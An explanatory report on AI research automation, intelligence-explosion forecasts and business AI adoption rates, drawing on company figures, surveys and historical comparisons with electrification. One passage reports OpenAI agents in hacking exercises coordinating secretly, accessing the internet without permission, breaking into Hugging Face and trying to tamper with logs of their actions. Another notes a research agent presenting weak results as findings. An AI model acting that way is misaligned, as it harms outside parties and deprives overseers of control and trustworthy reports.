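Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion driven by software is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way, but nobody has established whether they do. Human researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones, and AI researchers might get better at this, or better at choosing which ten ideas to test. Tadepalli's 49% does not account for the objection, because his model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for experiments and training.

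An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce there. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its new Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, and that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other projects waiting. The company also reports that its researchers now run more experiments each than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so AI agents may explain only part of the increase.

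### What AI research agents can do now

The evidence that AI can do a growing share of AI research comes largely from the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic calculated such figures by sorting its work into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by the staff time spent on it.

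OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would differ mainly in being more independent, because it would set its own research questions, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

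OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

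A doubling in seven months is fast, and the longer tasks improved even faster in proportion. But these percentages do not measure how much faster research goes. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would make the figures understate progress. They may also keep back work they expect agents to fail at, which would make AI's share of all research look larger than it is. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and OpenAI left out attempts with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks between January and July needed at least one human intervention.

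Some press accounts make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Kahn writes that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its people work. But the company's figure of 3.1 counts the time agents spend running, in eight-hour workdays, and agents can run without producing anything useful. OpenAI also says that people remain central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The evaluation group METR (2026) finds it credible that AI has begun to speed up progress in algorithms, but hard to tell by how much.

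The CRUX project, whose core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, tested AI on open-ended research, the part of research that company figures cover least. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would, giving it 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other, both clear rejections.

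The agent did all the engineering without human help, and it proposed research directions close to those the human authors had chosen. It tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. On both questions it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, and the agent responded by adding caveats. It finished with more than half its money unspent.

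Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The result also supports a thesis that Kapoor and Narayanan have publicly defended. However, the team saw nearly all the same failures when it repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published reviews and logs that outsiders can check. Both companies have since released stronger models.

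A newer benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), suggests quick progress in some respects. It tested nine agents on 15 open research problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed every check of research integrity, such as reporting baseline results correctly, on 11 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on six, and six of the nine agents never did. Almost every paper still scored zero under the strict rule that it must pass all the checks, not only those on integrity. That score overstates the failure, because 128 of the 135 submissions lacked required files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments.

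Choosing a good research question may be harder for AI than carrying out the research. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers read five papers in which an AI system had answered questions it had formulated itself. They scored the papers 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Neither thought any of the papers clearly belonged in a conference's main programme. AI reviewers are weaker judges than the experts CRUX recruited, but they made a similar complaint.

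These results bear on Tadepalli's estimate of how fast AI takes over new research tasks. His figure of 3.45 looks comfortably above the threshold of 1. He measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for it, and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He relies on METR's tests, in which the length of task that models can handle has doubled every 131 days since 2023. But the CRUX agent failed because it judged poorly what counted as an answer. If judgment improves more slowly than the ability to do long tasks, the estimate is too high.

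### Why mathematics is a special case

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of several mathematical results in late 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The answer is no, and Claude proved it by building a counterexample. Proof-checking programs accepted a formal version, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* On the same day Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, as Radar Digital (2026) reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...*

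These results refute the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know. They are a less certain guide to other fields, because a computer can check a formal proof cheaply and almost without error. Suppose an AI system makes attempts at $10 each and one in a thousand succeeds. If a program can check each attempt for $1, a success costs $11,000. If an expert has to spend a day on each, at $1,000, a success costs just over $1 million. Cheap checking also helps in training, since the model can learn from millions of machine-graded attempts. An agent can also use it to determine when it has finished, which the CRUX agent could not judge for itself. Its human graders needed days for a review.

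Mathematicians had also chosen the problems long before. Nobody asked AI to decide that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving.

Results in AI research are harder to check than in mathematics but easier than in medicine. A computer can measure whether a change to a training program makes it faster, and agents have already beaten human experts on narrow tasks like this. But finding out whether an idea still works in a model of the largest size, where the answer matters most, takes a great deal of computing power. Easy checking is also not enough to ensure that agents do well. OpenAI's agents did worst on the code that runs finished models, even though programmers can test it.

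### From faster research to faster growth

Explosive progress inside AI laboratories would not automatically cause explosive economic growth. In a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate and lower the labour share. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

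*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a condition for explosive growth across the whole economy that resembles the one for software. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this means that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

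In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a "singularity" within six years. This is the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite and the equations stop describing a real economy. The assumption that AI does all software research is itself in dispute, though the 5% looks modest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, so the speed of automation is again the central question.

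Physical equipment is the most likely limit on growth. Growiec and colleagues expect chips and robots to be the slowest-growing essential input once AI can do all cognitive work. Software can improve very quickly, but until robots can build factories and install machines, growth depends on how fast people can do it.

### Workers that install themselves

The claim that AI will escape normal adoption delays starts from a comparison with hiring:

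1. An AI agent that can do a remote employee's job can also learn it as a new employee would, by reading documents, using the firm's existing software and asking colleagues.
2. Firms take on new employees within weeks, without redesigning themselves.
3. Any integration that remains is mostly office work, which agents can also do.

On these premises, AI could enter a firm about as fast as the firm can hire. A stronger version of the argument also relies on AI improving itself. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prediction that automated AI engineers would themselves solve the remaining obstacles to automating everything. The quoted passage includes the caveat that regulation or social choices could easily slow the rollout in medicine and law.

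Agents can already do some of this work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes CRUX's first test, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details. At OpenAI, agents have become good enough at fixing problems with the research systems that fewer people post in one of the main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

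OpenAI is also the best example of how fast agents can spread in a willing firm. At the start of 2026, the median researcher there used them modestly. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and by October $2,400 worth. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace across the company's researchers. Few other firms could match this pace, because OpenAI makes the tool, pays less than the list price, does nearly all its work on computers and has no supplier to vet.

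The comparison with hiring leaves out the reasons firms trust new employees. An employee who steals data can go to prison, and can do only one person's work. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on hacking exercises, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

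The skills that would let an agent install itself, such as navigating unfamiliar systems and getting past obstacles, also make it dangerous to let in. More capable agents may therefore face stricter controls, which could lengthen some delays as the technical ones shrink. The interruption at OpenAI lasted weeks, and use of agents kept rising. A bank or a hospital would probably have stopped for much longer. Contracts and approvals were the part of the earlier hospital example that agents could not speed up, and an incident like this one would give the people who sign them a reason to take more time.

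### When forecasters expect it

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells the self-improvement argument as a story. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, a fictional American company uses it to speed up its own research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In December 2025 the group released a revised model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier one, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

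Other forecasters have moved the other way. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he said he now expects it sooner, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. His new forecast therefore depends on how similar AI research is to mathematics.

| Forecast | What it expects |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
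| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | More than a 50% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | About a 20% chance of such an explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
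| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, early 2026 | Central estimates in the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 2047 for machines better at every task, and 2116 for every occupation |

The rows describe different events, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Erdil's caution about an early explosion fits his research, since he led the study that produced the lowest estimate of r, 0.83 for computer chess. Yet his median date for full automation is 76 years earlier than the surveyed researchers' median.

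Forecast dates have mostly moved closer. Sarma and colleagues note that the survey's median date for machines being better at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and its median date for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. They also point out that none of these methods has a track record of forecasts whose dates have passed, so nobody knows which to trust. They suggest that planners drop the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can finish software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it does more than half of AI research.

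In late 2025 members of both camps wrote a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives (roughly, AI that can do what people can do). They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future, and that it might not arrive this decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kokotajlo and his colleagues, therefore accept that a sufficiently capable AI would break the pattern, though today's AI has not.

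Both sides thought that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research is done by AI, because a company uses its strongest models internally first and could automate most of its work before anybody outside noticed.

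## How fast firms are adopting AI compared with earlier technologies

Outsiders know more about how ordinary firms use AI than about how much research it does inside the companies that build it, because statistical agencies, universities and payment companies now measure firms' use every few weeks or months. Their estimates of adoption in 2026 range from about a quarter of American firms to nearly nine in ten organisations worldwide, mostly because they count different things.

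Breadth of adoption is the share of firms or people that use a technology at all, and depth is how much of their work they use it for. Breadth can be high while depth is low. Suppose a town has 99 shops with five workers each and a hospital with 1,000. Only the hospital uses AI, and 100 of its staff each use it for one hour of a forty-hour week. Then 1% of the town's firms use AI, 67% of its workers work for a firm that uses it, and 7% of its workers use it themselves. Any of these could be reported as "the adoption rate", but all three measure breadth, as do most headline figures about AI. Measured by depth, AI assists 0.2% of the hours worked in the town.

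### The S-shaped curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of the share of users over time is S-shaped. One reason is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption is slow at the start, when there are few users to learn from, and at the end, when few people are left to persuade. Another reason is that firms differ in how much they stand to gain. As a technology gets cheaper and better, it becomes profitable first for a few firms, then for the large middle group, and last for the few that have little use for it.

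The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic one:

yearly increase in s = k × s × (1 − s)

where s is the share of firms that use the technology and k measures how fast it spreads. If k is 0.5, the share grows by about 2 percentage points a year when 4% of firms are using the technology, by 12.5 points at 50%, and by only 4.5 points at 90%. Going from 5% to 95% takes about 12 years. If k is 0.15, it takes about 39.

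The formula assumes everybody eventually adopts. If only half of firms ever have a use for a technology, the curve flattens at 50%, but in its early years it looks much like a curve that will reach 100%. Early figures are therefore a poor guide to where adoption will stop.

### How factories took up electric motors

In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian Paul David told the longer history of the dynamo, which Baily and colleagues use as an example. He wanted to explain why computers had so far done so little for productivity.

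A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts on every floor. Owners therefore built their factories several storeys high around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, as History News Network describes. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, which was often not the best place for the work.

When factory owners first switched to electricity, many simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some power but brought almost no measurable gain in productivity, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The building, the layout and the flow of work stayed the same. Some owners then took an intermediate step and gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft.

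The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own small motor. Workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Buildings no longer had to bear the weight of overhead shafts, so owners could put up light, single-storey ones. Managers could place the machines in the order materials passed through them.

Unit drive took decades to spread mainly because it worked best in a new building, and the old buildings were still usable. Suppose an old steam factory costs $100 a day to run, while a new electric one costs $80 a day to run and another $30 a day to pay for the building. The owner of the steam factory keeps it, since $100 is less than $110. A newcomer has to pay $30 a day for a building either way, so it chooses electricity at $110 over steam at $130. The steam factory's owner switches only when the building wears out or electricity becomes much cheaper. Architects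 and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, and they could learn only by building some.

The first power stations opened in New York and London in 1881. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Motors reached about half of factory power around 1920, roughly when productivity gains began. Some economists objected that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and David later published further evidence for the comparison.

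### What the Census Bureau has counted

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides the most regular figures on AI use by American firms. Every two weeks it asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and about 20,000 reply. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes. By February 2024, 5.4% did, according to Taipei Times (2024). Bureau researchers said many businesses, such as barber shops, did not yet see a need for AI. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

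Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI used "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* recounts from the Bureau's interviews that some owners answered no because they did not think their business produced either, and others were using AI for work such as administration. That month, the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17.3%. Nearly all of that jump came from the new wording, so a graph that joins the two series greatly exaggerates how fast AI spread in late 2025.

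On the new wording, the share rose to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order. Since 19 October it has asked whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this is the new name for AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share was 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two rounds, so the new name seems to have made little difference. The Bureau adds a round every two weeks, and Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026) covers the 3 December release.

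Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison averaged the six rounds up to 4 October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and between 21% and 24% in every group below 50. AI use started rising later among the smallest firms. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December 2025 to May 2026, use had risen only among firms with 20 or more employees.

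Willison also describes a false alarm from September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Bureau's figures in which adoption among the largest firms appeared to have peaked at around 14% and fallen to 12%. Someone who expected the AI boom to end soon could have taken this for the top of the S-curve. The Bureau changed its question within months, and the share of large firms using AI then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

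Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. According to TechInformed's account of a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were.

### Why other estimates are much higher

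Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a customer as an AI adopter in a given month if the firm paid for at least one AI product or service. In September 2026, 55.9% of its customers were adopters, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the sample includes only the roughly 85,000 firms that use Ramp, which are unlikely to resemble the typical small business. Payment data miss free tools and AI features inside other software, so Ramp thinks its figure is probably too low even for its own customers.

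The two sources rank industries differently. In the Census data, health care was at 27.6% in early October, above the national rate. In Ramp's data, it is at 42.5%, well below the overall rate. Neither figure is much evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI spreads slowly in high-risk uses, because a clinic that drafts letters with AI counts the same as one that relies on it for diagnosis.

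Surveys of managers produce the highest estimates of AI adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four rich countries use AI. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of those respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so they hardly represent firms in general.

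*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI according to the Census Bureau, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers were at firms whose executives reported using AI. Allen thinks the results differ mainly because the surveys count different things. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Surveys that count workers therefore give much more weight to large firms than surveys that count firms.

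*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firm size therefore explains about 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. For the rest, Allen suggests that people who answer the Census survey may still think only substantial use counts, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Some managers also do not know that their staff use AI. In the Bureau's paper, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in any business function. Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributes.

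| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | October 2026 | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, in proportion to employees | 32% |
| Allen, from a survey of workers | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | Customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
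| Allen, from a survey of executives | November 2025 | Workers at firms that use AI | 78% |
| Benaich, from McKinsey's survey | May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |

Allen's three estimates differ by a factor of about four. The gap was wider in mid-2024, when 16 surveys gave rates between 5% and 40%. Estimates differ more than tenfold only when some measure breadth and others depth. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran the survey of workers, estimated in 2025 that generative AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all American work hours.

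### How much of the work AI does

In a newer study, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured use task by task. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but only one occupation in six passed 70%, and no single task passed 70%. They call this adoption "widespread but shallow".

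People with the same job who do the same task often differ in whether they use AI, and the models' abilities cannot explain why. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than earlier predictions of its usefulness to them implied, while workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs use it more. Bick and colleagues suggest compliance rules, privacy rules and modest technical skills as reasons for the lower use among clerical and administrative workers, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the limits lie outside the technology.

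In the Census Bureau's paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Tabarrok reports from the same survey that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI, while 15% had trained existing staff and 15% had built new workflows. Most of these firms resemble the factories David describes that installed electric motors but kept their old belts.

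Firms differ far more in how much they spend on AI than in whether they use it. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, enough to buy a $20 subscription for about four employees in five. The top 1% spent a median of $9,567.53 per employee, more than 600 times as much. Ramp's 55.9% adoption rate counts both kinds of firm equally. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published by Ramp, justifies a new focus on intensity by saying that the share of businesses using AI is rapidly approaching 100%. Ramp's own rate was still well short of that and rose by only 0.6 points in September, but the reasoning is sound, because the adoption rate becomes less informative as it nears 100%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, similarly concludes that most firms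 use AI not very intensively or not at all.

### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming also made the best-known comparison with earlier technologies. They measured each one from the launch of its first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT. In August 2024, nearly two years after that launch, 39.4% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that only 20% had used personal computers three years after their mass launch. Internet use was also about 20% after two years.

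Generative AI has kept its lead over earlier technologies in later rounds. The current version of Bick, Blandin and Deming's series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, puts the adoption rate at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024, higher than first published, and at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The comparison covers only the United States. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports rates ranging from more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to less than 10% in many poorer countries.

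Generative AI's lead in adoption depends partly on personal use. The three economists found that at work it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer, which caught on fairly quickly in offices but did not break the growth trend.

The logistic formula offers another way to compare technologies because it separates the speed of adoption, k, from its current level. The table shows k calculated from two points on each series, assuming each would eventually reach 100%.

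| What people measured | From | To | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of factory power | Under 5% around 1900 | About 50% around 1920 | 0.15 |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census) | 3.7% in September 2023 | About 10% in late 2025 | 0.5 |
| Firms using AI in any business function (Census) | 17.3% in November 2025 | 24.6% in October 2026 | 0.5 |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | 43.8% in September 2025 | 55.9% in September 2026 | 0.5 |
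| American adults using generative AI | 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 | 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 | 0.4 |

The sources give widely different estimates of how many firms and people use AI, but nearly the same estimate of how fast its use is spreading. If the logistic growth rate k stays at 0.5, half of American firms will report using AI around the start of 2029 and 90% in about 2033. But if only half of firms ever have a use for AI, the Census figure is already at the midpoint of its curve and its growth is about to slow. The data so far are consistent with both scenarios.

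The share of firms using AI is growing about three times as fast as electricity's share of factory power did. This comparison favors AI, because the Census figure measures how many firms use AI, while the electricity figure measures how much factories used electric power. A firm of a hundred people in which one manager writes emails with AI counts fully in the Census figure, but a factory with a hundred belt-driven machines and one electric motor would have added almost nothing to the electricity figure. The share of work hours in which people use AI is a closer match for the share of factory power. Generative AI had reached between 1% and 7% of work hours within three years of ChatGPT, a level that electric motors took about twenty years to reach. AI has therefore spread much faster so far by this measure too. But an electric motor did all the work that steam had done for the machine it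 drove, whereas AI may do very little of the work in an hour when someone uses it.

### Whether speed tells the two views apart

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, attribute the fast spread of generative AI partly to the fact that it runs on devices people already own and that anybody can use it by typing or speaking. A worker can try a chatbot within a minute, whereas a household that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and farms in many places had to wait for a power line for over thirty years after cities had electricity.

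For this reason both views predict fast take-up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect access to spread very quickly and reorganisation to take decades, while people who expect a discontinuity think both will be fast. The rapid growth in the number of users therefore gives little reason to prefer one view to the other. Slow take-up would have been more informative, because it would have counted against the view that AI will transform the economy by 2030.

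The two views do differ on depth of use, where the evidence is mixed. In November 2024 about 9% of American workers used generative AI every day and 31% used it at all. A year later the figures were 12% and 41%, so daily users remained about 29% of all users. According to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), a Gallup survey from February 2026 found that 13% of employees used AI daily and 50% used it at all, so daily users were about 26% of the total. Up to early 2026, then, more workers were using AI, but the typical user was not using it more often.

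How often people use AI is an imperfect measure of how deeply they use it, though, because an agent can do hours of work after a single request. Ramp's data suggest that the amount of AI work firms buy is growing quickly. Among customers that track their AI use through Ramp, the volume of text and code that models processed rose 37% in the four weeks to 23 October 2026. Spending rose only 9% because prices fell, so spending figures understate how fast use is deepening. These customers are probably heavier users than most firms, and four weeks is a short period.

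Workers may also take time to expand their use of AI after adopting it. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and that people whose work includes a task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suspect that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then find further uses for it. If they are right, the millions of people who took up AI in 2025 and 2026 will do more with it in the next few years even if the models stop improving.

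Electrification suggests a harder limit, because owners of steam factories could not adopt unit drive through learning alone and had to replace their buildings. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a firm's records and procedures. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses of AI depend on giving the model the right information about the business, which for some firms may mean expensive work to modernise their data. That is a smaller obstacle than replacing a factory building, and AI agents can do part of the work. But a firm whose procedures already work faces the same choice as the owner of a working steam factory, and may reasonably wait.

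In the factory example the newcomer switched first, and something similar may be happening with AI. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use among younger firms, and Allen cites research that found a sudden rise in the number of new AI-related businesses in 2023. If firms like those in Ramp's top 1% grow at the expense of their competitors, AI could become deeply embedded in the economy even if most existing firms never reorganise. How quickly that happens depends on whether heavy users get better results than other firms.

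## Why using AI does not quickly change a firm's results

An AI tool can save every employee time without improving the company's results, because the saving can shrink at each stage between the task and the profit. Consider a consultancy with 100 employees, $20 million a year in sales, a payroll of $10 million and a profit of $2 million. Each employee works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them, or 20%, on drafting and searching. An AI tool cuts the time this takes by 30%, which saves 2.4 hours, or 6% of the week. But somebody has to check the tool's output. If that takes each employee 48 minutes a week, the saving falls to 1.6 hours, or 4%.

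Suppose that licences, training and legal review cost the consultancy $100,000 a year. Its profit then depends on what happens to the 1.6 hours:

| What happens | Sales | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20.0m | $18.0m | $2.0m |
| Nobody puts the freed time to use | $20.0m | $18.1m | $1.9m |
| Four employees leave and the firm does not replace them | $20.0m | $17.7m | $2.3m |
| The same, but rivals save as much and prices fall by 1.5% | $19.7m | $17.7m | $2.0m |

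The same tool can lower profit by 5% or raise it by 15%.

### Where the saving goes

The loss in the second row is probably the most common. A saving of 1.6 hours a week comes to 19 minutes a day, scattered between other tasks. Employees may spend that time on a more careful report or a longer break, neither of which brings in a sale. Firm size also matters. A firm with 100 people in similar jobs can manage with four fewer, but in a firm with ten, the time saved adds up to less than half of one person's job, which is too little to cut a position.

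The consultancy could use the time to write more proposals instead. It would sell more only if clients wanted more advice and the partner who approves proposals had time to read them. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, quotes the workplace consultant Brian Elliott, who says that AI has made writing code faster but has not sped up working out what to do with it.

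A tool also saves less if it lacks the firm's information. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, describes a corporate lawyer whose firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool. She kept using ChatGPT because it gave her better drafts, but she would not rely on it for sensitive contracts because it did not remember her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

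Liability can stop a project. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that might have to answer for an AI agent's mistakes are stopping the activity. For example, a bank could have to pay if an agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want.

In the last row of the table, the firm does everything right but its customers get the benefit. A Fortune (2026) article on executives' comments about AI in earnings calls raises the possibility that the payoff will take the form of cheaper and more abundant output and never appear in measured productivity. This is still a gain for the economy, if statisticians measure prices well, but it may look like a failure to the firm that paid for the tool.

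Integration costs come on top of these losses. Rahul Kapoor, a management professor at Wharton (not to be confused with Sayash Kapoor), says that besides the model, a firm needs good data, redesigned workflows, skilled staff, rules for using AI, and often new routines. He advises firms to choose AI uses that can share these. Suppose the consultancy has to spend $500,000 cleaning up its client records before the tool works. At a net saving of $300,000 a year, it earns the money back in 20 months. If three tools that each save that much can use the same records, it earns the money back in less than seven months.

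### What the experiments measured

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can save time on particular tasks. In a randomised trial, developers using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, wrote a small web server about 56% faster. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports this result alongside three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs, who completed 26% more tasks. It also reports that access to Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews, by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and by 8% to 9% at Accenture. The measures differ, but the gains were smaller in ordinary work than in the set exercise.

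In the best-known study outside software, an AI tool suggested replies to customer-support agents. Their productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which reviews the literature. Customer support is a favourable case because answering customers fills most of the job, a manager can count the problems each agent solves, and another customer is usually waiting, so agents can immediately use the time they save. Few office jobs have all these features.

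Workers can also be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them 20% faster, as the blogger Philipp Dubach recounts. The estimate of the slowdown was imprecise, ranging from 2% to 39%, but even the low end contradicts the developers' belief.

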